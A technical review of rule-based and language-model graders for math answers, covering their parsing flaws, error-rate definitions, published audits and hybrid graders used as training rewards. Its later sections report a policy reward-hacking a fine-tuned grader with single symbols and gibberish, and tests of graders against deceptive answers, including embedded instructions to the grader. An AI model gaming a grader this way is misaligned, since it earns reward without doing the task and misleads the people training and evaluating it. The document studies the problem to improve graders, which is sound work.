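Hugging Face compared three graders on MATH. The grader in the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing models, gave a score of 8.0%, the Qwen2.5-Math grader gave 12.9%, and Math-Verify gave 13.3%. Hugging Face presents the higher scores as evidence of accuracy, but accepting more wrong answers would also raise the score. The graders' designs are a better guide to which errors to expect.

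| Grader | Method | A correct answer it rejects | A wrong answer it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Compares normalised strings | `0.5` for `\frac{1}{2}` | `1,2` for `12` |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Normalises, then subtracts in SymPy | `0.333333` for `1/3` | `x+y=0` for `2x+4y+z-19=0` |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Tries strings, numbers, lists and matrices, then SymPy | `5,3,2` for the set `2,3,5` | `[1,2]` for the interval `(1,2)` |
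| PRIME | Tries a strict grader, then a lenient one | `5,3,2` for the set `2,3,5` | `500` for `5` |
| Math-Verify | Compares SymPy objects by type | `1<x<2` for `(1,2)` | `36-4x^2` for `4(3-x)(3+x)` when the question asks for factors |

The harness and the DAPO grader share most of their normalisation code, which comes from the evaluation of the Minerva model. The harness's list of words to delete includes "ft", for feet. Deleting those letters turns `\left(`, the LaTeX command for a large opening bracket, into `\le(`, and `\le` is the command for "less than or equal to". NVIDIA's copy of the DAPO grader has the same list without "ft".

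One version of the harness also returns "no" whenever SymPy can't parse an answer, without first checking whether the two strings are identical. If SymPy can't parse the reference answer, a policy could reproduce it exactly and still be marked wrong.

The Qwen2.5-Math grader accepts numbers that differ by up to one part in 10,000, so it treats 10,000 and 10,001 as equal. To allow for percentages, it also accepts an answer 100 times too large or too small. This matches 50 with 0.5, as intended, but it also marks an answer correct when the policy has confused metres with centimetres. When the grader compares lists, it can ignore the type of bracket and so accept a closed interval in place of an open one.

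The training library verl includes the DAPO grader and the grader from *PRIME* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method added to verl's main branch on March 12, 2025. PRIME runs two graders in turn and accepts an answer if either grader accepts it.

PRIME's strict grader comes from OpenAI's PRM800K project, and *Math Grader* documents a copy of it. It requires fractions in lowest terms, so it deliberately rejects 2/4 when the reference answer is 1/2. It also requires the outer brackets to match, and it accepts a whole number only when the reference answer is a whole number. *VLMEvalKit / math_utils /grader.py* contains a copy of the lenient grader, which has the same tolerance and percentage rule as Qwen2.5-Math's grader. It accepts 2/4 for 1/2 and the interval (1, 2) for (1, 2]. Running the lenient grader after the strict one therefore cancels the strict grader's requirements.

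The lenient grader also has a security problem. If an answer contains π, the code replaces the symbol with a number and passes the result to Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code. NVIDIA's guide warns against using `eval()` on answers a model has written.

### Regrading the Open LLM Leaderboard

The leaderboard's 1,324 math problems all came from the hardest level of MATH. Hugging Face's regrading raised scores on them by an average of 4.66 points, or about 61 problems per model, for a net change of about 229,000 verdicts across all the models.

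The old grader often failed to parse the answers it found. Hugging Face lists a union of two intervals, a matrix and `100%` among the answers the grader couldn't parse. The grader also reduced the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, to 0. Any other plane written in the same form would also become 0, and the harness normalises the reference too, so this fault could produce false positives as well as false negatives.

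Even after parsing both answers successfully, the old grader rejected several equivalent pairs:

- 1/3 and 0.333333
- 7√(1/2) and 7√0.5
- k = 1 and 1
- {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4}
- two identical matrices

Average scores rose by 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra, and a few models gained almost 90 points in one of these subjects. The Qwen models' scores more than doubled. NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the math ranking, and models derived from Qwen took nearly all the places just below them. In the overall ranking, which also covered other subjects, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

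Hugging Face did not report any human check of the newly accepted answers, so some of the gain could come from new false positives. But most of the examples it published are clear mistakes by the old grader.

### What the comparison cannot settle

No program can decide equality for every pair of mathematical expressions. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that the problem is undecidable for a class of expressions whose components include π, the exponential function, sine and absolute value. A better version of SymPy could handle more cases, but not all.

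SymPy's `equals` method evaluates both expressions at random points. A clear difference at one point shows that they aren't equal, and agreement at several is strong evidence that they are. When the method can't determine whether they're equal, it returns `None`. Python treats `None` as false in a condition, so a grader that doesn't check for it marks the undecided answer wrong.

Competition answers rarely come near this theoretical limit, and missing context is a more common problem. For example, √(x²) equals x if x is positive but not if x is negative. If the question states that x is positive but the grader receives only the two answers, it has no basis for treating √(x²) and x as equal.

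Units can cause a grader to accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. If the correct answer is 5 km, a grader that deletes units accepts 5 cm and rejects 5,000 m. A grader that keeps units as text rejects 5 cm, but it still rejects 5,000 m, and it also rejects a bare 5 when the question has already specified kilometres.

How much rounding a grader should allow also depends on the question. PRIME's grader tries both the exact value of π and 3.14, so it accepts 78.5 for 25π. It should do so if the question said to use 3.14, but not if it asked for an exact answer.

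Some problems ask only for an expression to be rewritten in a particular form. Zhang and colleagues include one that asks for the complete factorisation of 36 − 4x², with the reference 4(3 − x)(3 + x). Their toolkit correctly accepts −4(x − 3)(x + 3), which the older graders rejected. But a purely symbolic comparison would also accept 36 − 4x², copied from the question. The same applies to questions that ask for a simplified expression or a reduced fraction. In an example from *math rubric*, the documentation of a reward function built on Math-Verify, the prompt is "Simplify." and the reference is 2(x + 3). The answer 2x + 6 receives full reward, and so would any other expression with the same value.

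Dataset builders can avoid some of these cases by stating the unit and precision in the question and leaving out problems that test only the form of an answer. For the others, the grader needs access to the question or a rule about form, such as PRM800K's requirement for reduced fractions. In MARIO Eval, if the rules reject an answer or crash, a language model identifies the answer type from the question and the reference, and the rules run again. The model judges equivalence itself only if the rules crash a second time. The second run can accept a correct answer whose type the rules had misidentified, but the model never reviews answers that the rules have accepted, so MARIO Eval wouldn't catch the copied 36 − 4x².

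## How often math graders are wrong

Published false negative rates for math graders range from about 5% to 65%. The studies use different graders, models and datasets, and they also define the rate differently. Some divide the number of wrongly rejected responses by the number of correct responses, while others divide it by the number of rejections.

### One set of mistakes, three error rates

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct, and the grader's recall is 0.86. The grader accepts 516 of the correct responses and rejects 84. It also accepts 2 of the 400 wrong responses and rejects the other 398. The 84 false negatives are 14% of the correct responses, 8.4% of all responses and 17% of the 482 rejections (the false omission rate).

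That rate depends heavily on how often the model is right. If a share p of the responses is correct, and the grader has recall R and false positive rate F, then

$$\text{false omission rate} = \frac{p(1-R)}{p(1-R) + (1-p)(1-F)}$$

The table below shows the same grader (R = 0.86 and F = 0.5%) applied to three models. The last column gives precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct.

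| Correct responses in 1,000 | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones rejected | False omission rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28 | 796 | 3% | 97.7% |
| 600 | 84 | 398 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 900 | 126 | about 100 | 56% | 99.9% |

When 900 responses are correct, more than half of the rejections are mistakes, because there are few wrong responses to reject. Likewise, as the policy improves during training, a growing share of its zero rewards goes to correct rollouts, even if the grader's recall stays the same.

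Precision also depends on how often the model answers correctly. On problems a model solves only 1% of the time, this grader would accept about 9 correct responses and 5 wrong ones in every 1,000, for a precision of 63%. Precision above 99% on a strong model's responses therefore doesn't guarantee similar precision on the hardest problems in a training set, where a lone false positive gets the largest advantage.

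Recall and the false positive rate don't depend directly on the share of correct responses, so they are easier to compare across studies. They can still vary with the kinds of answers the questions require.

### Recall on responses from real models

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three graders on responses to problems from MATH and three newer collections used for reinforcement learning: DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. They took 1,000 problems from each of the four collections and generated 8,000 responses, 2,000 per collection, using two ordinary Qwen2.5 models and two reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

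OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the labels by comparing each extracted answer with the reference answer, given the question. Two people then labelled 1,000 responses, including 200 to general-science questions, under the same instructions. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The comparison of the three graders used only responses from the larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives each grader's recall. The last column covers general-science questions from a fifth dataset, WebInstruct-Verified.

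| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The average recall of 86% is for verl's string matcher alone, although the paper's introduction presents it as the average for rule-based graders in general. The two graders that parse LaTeX reject 7% or 8% of correct responses, compared with 14% for the string matcher, so a project can avoid about half of the string matcher's false negatives by switching to an existing library.

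Parsing didn't stop graders from rejecting correct answers on harder data. Of the math datasets, Skywork-OR1 was where all three graders had their lowest recall, and even Math-Verify rejected 12% of the correct responses there. In one published example, the question asks for an angle β, and the grader rejects 45° when the reference is π/4. In another, it rejects n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference uses the equivalent combination symbol for choosing 4 items from n. On the general-science questions, which have more varied answers, two of the three graders rejected more than half of the correct responses.

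A random baseline in the paper gives a rough estimate of Math-Verify's false omission rate, the share of its rejections that were mistaken. For each response that Math-Verify rejected, the baseline guesses at random whether it is correct. The baseline's precision therefore puts the rate at about 24% on MATH, 7% on DeepScaleR, and 18% on both ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. The estimates are noisy, because the baseline picked out between 30% and 53% of the correct responses when it should have picked out half.

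Even so, the estimates show that an error rate can mislead depending on its denominator. Math-Verify accepted a larger share of correct answers on MATH than on Skywork-OR1 (a recall of 0.95 against 0.88), but the estimated share of its rejections that were wrong (the false omission rate) was also higher on MATH. This is probably because the model solved most of the MATH problems and gave few wrong answers for the grader to reject.

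Every grader had a precision of at least 0.988 on the mathematical datasets, with the lowest value from Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1. A strong model produced these responses, which tends to raise precision. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern from another study, in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct responses on a 500-problem subset of MATH and accepted no wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also conclude from Math-Verify's results on all four models that recall falls as models get stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the two reasoning models and was higher on the two ordinary ones. They explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and harder to match. Recall counts only correct responses, so the hard problems that a weak model fails don't affect the grader's recall on that model.

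This explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. The two stronger models also reason at much greater length, which could affect how they write their answers. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 0.93 recall by itself, so the 7-billion-parameter one must have averaged about 0.91, which means the weaker of the two had slightly lower recall.

The labels came from GPT-4o, which was instructed to judge whether an answer matched the reference without solving the problem, so a correct answer counts as wrong when the reference is wrong. GPT-4o was also given the extracted answer instead of the whole response, so the audit probably misses many cases in which the extractor picked the wrong passage. The recall figures therefore mostly describe the comparison step, and the recall of a whole pipeline could be lower.

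### Reviewing the rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected responses that a grader had rejected. They generated four responses to each of about 250,000 Big-Math problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the smaller of the two reasoning models above. They then graded the responses with PRIME's grader and kept the 226,000 responses, to 95,000 problems, that contained a boxed answer but got no reward.

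Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then reviewed each rejection. A response counted as a false negative only if both models judged it correct, as they did for 87,000 responses, or 38.5% of the rejections. For 40,000 of the 95,000 problems, the grader had rejected at least one correct response.

The abstract of *TinyV* uses a different denominator: "over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives". Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so the 87,000 false negatives are about 9% of all responses. Taken literally, the abstract's figure is about four times too high.

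The same counts give an upper limit on the grader's recall. It rejected 226,000 boxed responses out of a million, so it accepted at most about 774,000. Even if all of those were correct, the 87,000 correct responses it rejected would limit its recall to 774/(774 + 87), or about 90%. The true figure is lower if some of the 774,000 had no box or were false positives. This is consistent with the recall of 0.86 to 0.93 that Huang and colleagues measured. The 38.5% looks much worse than their 7% to 14% because it is a share of rejected responses rather than of correct ones.

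#### What the grader missed

Xu and colleagues used Grok-3-mini to sort the false negatives into seven classes with 31 subclasses. The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response, as in two pairs that symbolic algebra can't match. In one, the reference is "Any odd number of participants" and the response is "odd". In the other, the reference is a full sentence giving the rent of two types of room, and the response gives the same two amounts labeled A and B.

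Differences in formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in the reference answer and an inequality in the response. The mix of errors depends on the dataset. More than half of the rejected responses to CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, were correct. DAPO's dataset, which has only integer answers, would avoid most of these errors.

#### How reliable the count is

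Xu and colleagues manually checked 200 of the responses that both models had judged correct and found one mistake, an answer with a missing component. This is good evidence that few of the 87,000 are incorrect. They don't report a similar check of the other 139,000 rejections, so the true rate could be higher than 38.5% if one or both models failed to recognise correct responses among them.

Whether the grader made an error sometimes depends on how precise an answer the question asks for. The published examples of false negatives include 1.3% where the reference answer is 1.27%, and 85.71 where it is 600/7. If the question asked for an exact value or for two decimal places, one or both of these answers would be wrong.

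One example also seems to be wrong as printed. The reference lists two runs of consecutive integers, 10 to 14 and −2 to 2, but the response gives the first as 11, 12, 13 and 14, omitting the 10. The prompt for the two labelling models could encourage this kind of leniency, because it tells them to look for false negatives and all four of its worked examples are correct answers. Requiring both models to agree is some protection, but both received the same prompt.

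### How far to trust a language model's labels

Labels from a language model are useful for an audit only if they are more accurate than the grader. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 cases in which the grader Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. People reviewed the cases and decided that o3 was right in 158 (94%) and Math-Verify in 10.

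The answers in this test were equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions, which are harder for a rule-based grader than the integers in many training sets. The result strongly supports using a capable model to settle disagreements about such answers. It doesn't measure either grader's overall accuracy, because people reviewed only the cases in which the graders disagreed, and a correct answer that both rejected would have been missed.

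Huang and colleagues covered that gap better by having people label a sample of all responses, whereas Xu and colleagues checked only responses that had already passed both models. The labelling models in both audits were large and, unlike most rule-based graders, had access to the question. Their occasional errors are unlikely to account for false negative rates of around 10%. These errors matter more for precision, because a labeller that is wrong 1% of the time can't reliably measure the precision of a grader whose true figure is 99.5%.

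### Rewriting answers so that no labels are needed

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests graders on pairs of answers already known to be equivalent or different, so no person or model has to judge whether the grader was right. The method, called metamorphic testing, takes a reference answer such as `\frac{1}{2}` and rewrites it. Some rewrites can't change the meaning, such as adding a period or using `\dfrac`, which only prints the fraction larger. If the grader rejects one of these, that is a false negative. Other rewrites deliberately change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, and if the grader accepts one of these, that is a false positive.

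Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, in 14 categories, to 4,990 answers. About 3,000 of the answers came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in those datasets, too few to test. Four graders produced 307,420 verdicts on the rewrites:

- the string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of models
- a cascade that tries matching strings, then numbers within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, then SymPy
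- Math-Verify set to look for LaTeX
- Math-Verify set to look for plain expressions

Xin scored each grader only on the categories it is meant to handle. The normaliser, for example, isn't meant to reduce fractions, so rejecting 2/4 for 1/2 didn't count against it. The first column of figures below gives Xin's results. The second, calculated from Xin's counts, covers all 31,266 meaning-preserving rewrites that at least one grader is meant to handle.

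| Grader | Accepted, claimed categories | Accepted, all 31,266 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87% | 100% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% | 100% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a difference on identical inputs, but the categories each grader claims to handle contain different numbers of rewrites. On the full set, the normaliser loses its lead over the cascade because it rejects all 634 rewritten sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. Deciding which categories a grader claims to handle requires judgement, which here makes a difference of eight points. Xin published the category assignments so that others could dispute them.

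Removing the 2,000 generated answers also changes the four acceptance rates, which become 87.8%, 88.3%, 84.1% and 57.5%, in the order of the table. Xin says the ordering stays the same, but the top two graders trade places. The range narrows from 41 points to 31.

#### Two settings of one library

The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Reporting only "graded with Math-Verify" therefore omits a setting that can change about half of the verdicts on inputs like these.

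Few users should see a difference that large. Math-Verify's default search covers plain expressions as well as LaTeX, although Xin calls the LaTeX setting the default. By Xin's figures, the LaTeX setting rejects 20% of all the rewrites, the plain-expression setting rejects 58%, and the two disagree on 50%. About 14% must therefore fail under both settings, so a grader that accepts an answer whenever either setting does would accept about 86%. Math-Verify's default may not behave exactly like this combined grader, but its acceptance rate is probably closer to 86% than to the plain-expression setting's 42%.

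#### Whitespace and punctuation

Extra spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain-expression setting. Xin concludes that untidy strings, which are easy to clean up, are the main problem, and difficult LaTeX matters much less. In an earlier report, Hugging Face had blamed LaTeX parsing when one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers.

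Changes to whitespace or punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures partly because they made up about half of the test (15,704 of 31,266 rewrites). The LaTeX setting rejected rewritten sets at nearly the same rate, 37.5% compared with 37.2%, but sets accounted for only 3.8% of the failures because the test had few of them. With enough sets in the test, they would have appeared to be the grader's main weakness.

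Xin's advice to clean up strings still holds because the rates themselves are high. Outside the whitespace and punctuation category, the LaTeX setting accepts about 97% of rewrites, including every unreduced fraction. A few lines of code that strip trailing periods and line breaks would remove most of its failures on this test.

How much they would help in training depends on the answer format. If a response ends with `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}.`, the period is outside the box, so an extractor that counts braces leaves it out. If a response ends with "Answer: 1/2.", the period reaches the comparison code unless the extractor removes it.

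Xin also put 19,952 answers in boxes, and the LaTeX setting accepted only 75.1% of them. This is surprising because Hugging Face recommends that format. The cause may be references stored without delimiters, which the LaTeX search can miss. The acceptance rates above exclude these results because Xin treated them as a difference between specifications.

#### From constructed strings to real responses

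Models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often, so none of these percentages is a false negative rate for training, as Xin acknowledges. The rate for real responses could be lower, because a model might seldom write the strings that a grader handles worst. Math-Verify rejected about 7% of the correct responses in the audit by Huang and colleagues, while its LaTeX setting rejected 20% of Xin's rewrites, which suggests that the real rate is lower. Xin's argument that the measurements are a lower bound because real responses contain further kinds of variation therefore doesn't hold.

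Constructed tests are better for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur, and they cover only the variations someone thought of. For example, no rule in the suite would turn "Any odd number of participants" into "odd", although such language differences were the most common cause of false negatives in *TinyV*.

### Rejections and crashes

The cascade and the normaliser accept the same 87% of the rewrites. The normaliser returns a verdict on every rewrite, but some of its verdicts are wrong. The cascade's verdicts are all correct, but it returns none for 12.7% of the rewrites, including every set and every unreduced fraction, because it fails to parse the answer.

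Xin measures this with coverage, the share of inputs on which a grader returns any verdict. Each comparison ran in a separate process with a five-second limit, so the test could record a crash or timeout separately from a rejection. A policy in training gets the same reward for both if the code gives 0 in each case. The difference still matters for repairs, because the cascade needs a better parser, while the normaliser needs better rules for deciding equality.

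Coverage also affects the false positive rate. A grader that crashes on every wrong answer of some type never accepts one, so dividing by the number of inputs would give it a false positive rate of 0% on that type. Xin divides by the number of verdicts instead, and lists the rate as "not applicable" where a grader returned none.

### When 10,001 counts as 10,000

The cascade's one systematic false positive comes from its relative tolerance. It accepts an answer a for a reference r if

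$$|a-r| \le 0.0001 \cdot |r|$$

If the answer is too large by 1, the left side is 1, and the condition becomes r ≥ 10,000, so the cascade should accept off-by-one answers only when the reference is at least 10,000. Xin tested 1,287 off-by-one answers. The cascade accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more and rejected the other 1,081. The other three graders rejected all 1,287.

The error that the cascade accepts grows with the size of the reference answer. For a reference of 1,000,000, the cascade accepts any whole number within 100 of it, including 200 wrong answers.

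The false positive rate for off-by-one answers averaged 16.0% over the test, but this only reflects how many large reference answers the sample contained. The rate would be zero on AIME problems, whose answers stop at 999, and 100% on a set of counting problems with answers in the millions, where miscounting by one is an easy mistake.

The Qwen2.5-Math grader and the lenient half of PRIME's grader share this fault, which an average precision can hide. The Qwen2.5-Math grader's precision rounded to 1.00 on all four mathematical datasets that Huang and colleagues used, presumably because few sampled responses were wrong but close enough to a large whole-number answer to be accepted. But if a policy regularly miscounts by one on a problem with a large answer, the grader will reward that mistake every time. Comparing whole numbers exactly and keeping the tolerance for decimals would fix the fault.

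## Adding a language model as a second grader

Most mistakes by rule-based math graders are rejections of correct answers, so a second grader helps most with the answers the rules reject. A hybrid grader runs the rules first and accepts whatever they accept. It passes each rejected answer to a language model, along with the reference answer and often the question, and rewards the rollout if the model judges the two answers equivalent. Unlike symbolic algebra, a language model can match answers written in ordinary language.

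### How the two graders combine

Suppose the rules have recall R and false positive rate F. Among the rollouts they reject, the model accepts a share r of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. The hybrid then has

$$\text{recall} = R + (1-R)\,r \qquad\qquad \text{false positive rate} = F + (1-F)\,f$$

Neither figure can be lower than it is with the rules alone. The model never reviews answers that the rules accept, so the hybrid keeps the rules' false positives, such as accepting 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. Any new false positive is a wrong answer that the rules rejected and the model accepted.

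The table below applies the formulas to rules with a recall of 0.86 and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Of the answers the rules reject, the model accepts half of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. These rates are close to what Huang and colleagues' measurements imply for a small, untuned model.

| Correct rollouts in 1,000 | Grader | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Precision |
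|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Rules | 516 | 2 | 99.6% |
| 600 | Hybrid | 558 | 10 | 98.2% |
| 10 | Rules | about 9 | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | Hybrid | about 9 | 25 | 27% |

The hybrid is clearly better on problems that the policy often solves. On very hard problems, it recovers almost no correct rollouts because there are few to recover, and it accepts five times as many wrong ones.

Youden's J improves only if (1 − R)r exceeds (1 − F)f. If the rules have a recall of 0.86 and r is one half, the model can accept up to 7% of the wrong answers the rules rejected without lowering J. This limit shrinks as the rules' recall rises, and at a recall of 0.99 it is 0.5%.

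Using a small model alone would be worse. On DeepScaleR problems, Huang and colleagues' untuned grader, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted only 77% of correct answers, compared with 93.5% for Math-Verify and 96.8% for the two combined. They attribute the low figure to overthinking, in which a small reasoning model reasons its way to rejecting an obvious match. The hybrid's precision was 98.6% on DeepScaleR but only 95.4% on Skywork-OR1, where Math-Verify's was 98.8%. On Skywork-OR1, adding the model therefore almost quadrupled the share of accepted answers that were wrong, from 1.2% to 4.6%.

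### Training with a hybrid grader

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 1,024 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They changed the grader between runs but always kept Math-Verify as its first stage. The table gives the scores of the best checkpoint from each run. The first two rows are averages over six math benchmarks, and the last is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

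| Training data | Before training | Rules only | Rules + untuned 1.5B model | Rules + general-verifier | Rules + their own fine-tuned 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | not run | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | not run | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The untuned model added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and lengthened training by 25.7%. The rules-only policy still scored lower when it was trained for longer. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to compare answers, added between 1.9 and 3.6 points. The largest gain came on the science data, where Math-Verify had low recall and so rejected the largest share of correct answers.

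Each figure comes from one run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The DeepScaleR gain includes a rise from 15.3% to 20.4% on AIME 2024, which equals about one and a half problems. The improvement on all three datasets is better evidence than any single row.

### TinyV and the groups with no accepted rollout

Xu and colleagues measured where false negatives harm training. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 hard Big-Math problems with PRIME's rule-based grader, then had two large language models regrade the rollouts. Early in training, PRIME's grader found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems. Regrading by the language models lowered that figure to about 35%.

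In a batch of 128 problems, that difference amounts to about 19 groups that should have provided a training signal but didn't. The only accepted rollout in a group gets the largest possible advantage whether it is right or wrong, so a second grader can help most in these groups, but its mistakes also do the most harm there. The gap narrowed later in training, as the policy solved more problems.

TinyV, Xu and colleagues' second grader, is a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct. Some of the correct answers had actually been rejected by a grader, and a larger model wrote the others by putting correct answers in different notation. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". It runs only after PRIME's grader rejects an answer, and adds about 6% overhead to training. Xu and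 colleagues also trained a version that reasons first, but dropped it because it was too slow.

TinyV raised the average score over four benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of that gain comes from one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Change for Qwen2.5-7B | Change for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH500 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
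| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average without HardVerify-Math | +0.2 | +1.6 |

Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math from 250 questions whose answers are hard for rules to check. They also chose training problems on which PRIME's grader had rejected correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that a second grader helps a policy learn to answer questions of this kind. It is weak evidence about a typical training set, where the gain would probably be smaller. PRIME's grader marked the answers on the other three benchmarks, so it may have missed some of the improvement.

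Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that accurate rewards change the policy more at each step than rewards with false negatives do. The training runs are better evidence than the proof, which assumes that the gap between the two policies' success rates stays the same from one step to the next. That assumption may not hold, and a larger change isn't always an improvement.

### A more accurate grader can add little

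xVerify is a family of graders with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained them on about 43,000 labelled responses to math, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. An xVerify model reads the question, the whole response and the reference answer, then outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect". On the math part of a test set labelled by people, the models were right about 95% to 97% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify.

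Gupta and Joshi report, however, that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a source of rewards. One likely reason is that the test set included many responses to prompts that didn't specify an answer format. Math-Verify often fails to find the answer in such responses, but they report that the policy in the xVerify study learned to box its answers, which would remove much of xVerify's advantage.

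A grader's accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error it makes. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on science and math responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. When the graders received the full response and had room to reason, xVerify-3B-Ia judged 81% of the math responses accurately but accepted only 57% of the correct ones. General-verifier accepted 88% of the correct ones, yet its accuracy was only 69%, so most of its errors must have been accepting wrong responses. A second grader like general-verifier would recover many correct rollouts that the first grader had rejected, but it would also reward many wrong ones. The comparison may be unfair to general-verifier, because Li and colleagues gave every grader xVerify's own prompt.

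*CompassVerifier* (2025) is another family of trained graders, intended for both evaluation and reward. Gupta and Joshi report that when graders in that study disagreed about an answer, the answer was usually wrong, which suggests that model graders tend to accept too many answers.

### When the policy exploits the second grader

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model in their hybrid to try to improve it. They sampled the model's judgements of real responses, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the model's average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

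The fine-tuned grader made training worse. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply. Huang and colleagues also computed an oracle reward at each checkpoint by having GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems. This reward didn't rise with the training reward, and it fell steeply towards the end. The policy had stopped solving problems and was submitting either a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, and the fine-tuned grader often accepted these as equivalent to the reference answer.

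The policy's best checkpoint still scored 55.6, slightly above the rules-only run, but it came before the collapse. The rewards also diverged after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. On the science data, even the best checkpoint scored below the untrained model.

#### Why the test set gave no warning

The test set contained ordinary models' serious attempts to solve the problem. Meaningless answers were too rare to affect the accuracy figure. Training changes the mix of answers, because the policy produces more of whatever earns a reward. A kind of answer absent from the test set can come to dominate the rollouts, and then the grader's accuracy on other answers hardly matters.

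A meaningless answer has the greatest advantage over an honest attempt on hard problems. In a separate test, the fine-tuned model accepted about 30% of answers that consisted of empty symbols. At that rate, such an answer gets six times the average reward of an honest attempt on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, but only half as much on a problem it solves 60% of the time. Because the same symbol works whatever the question is, a habit that the policy learns on hard problems can easily spread to the others.

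Fine-tuning on ordinary answers did nothing to prevent this. Huang and colleagues tested graders on 471 DeepScaleR problems with 13 kinds of deceptive or meaningless answers. The table shows how often each grader accepted them. The second-to-last column gives each grader's worst result in six representative categories, which also include embedded instructions to the grader and statements that the answer is correct.

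| Grader | Reasons first? | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Worst category | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B model | Yes | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | No |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | Yes | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes |
| general-verifier | Yes | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | Not tested |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | No | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | Not tested |
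| xVerify-3B-Ia | No | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | No |

The highest rate for any grader was 77.9%, from a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Larger models tend to do better but can still be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. The very different results for the same 72-billion-parameter model suggest that the rate depends heavily on the prompt and the inputs, so published figures can't show that a particular set-up is safe.

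These rates don't fully predict exploitation either. The untuned model was nearly as easy to fool with symbols as the fine-tuned one, and easier to fool with gibberish, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to discover how to fool it. That explanation is incomplete, since a policy with the same starting point did exploit the fine-tuned model. Chance may also have contributed, and so may the prompt, which included the question only for the trained graders. A run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

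#### Graders that give the verdict directly

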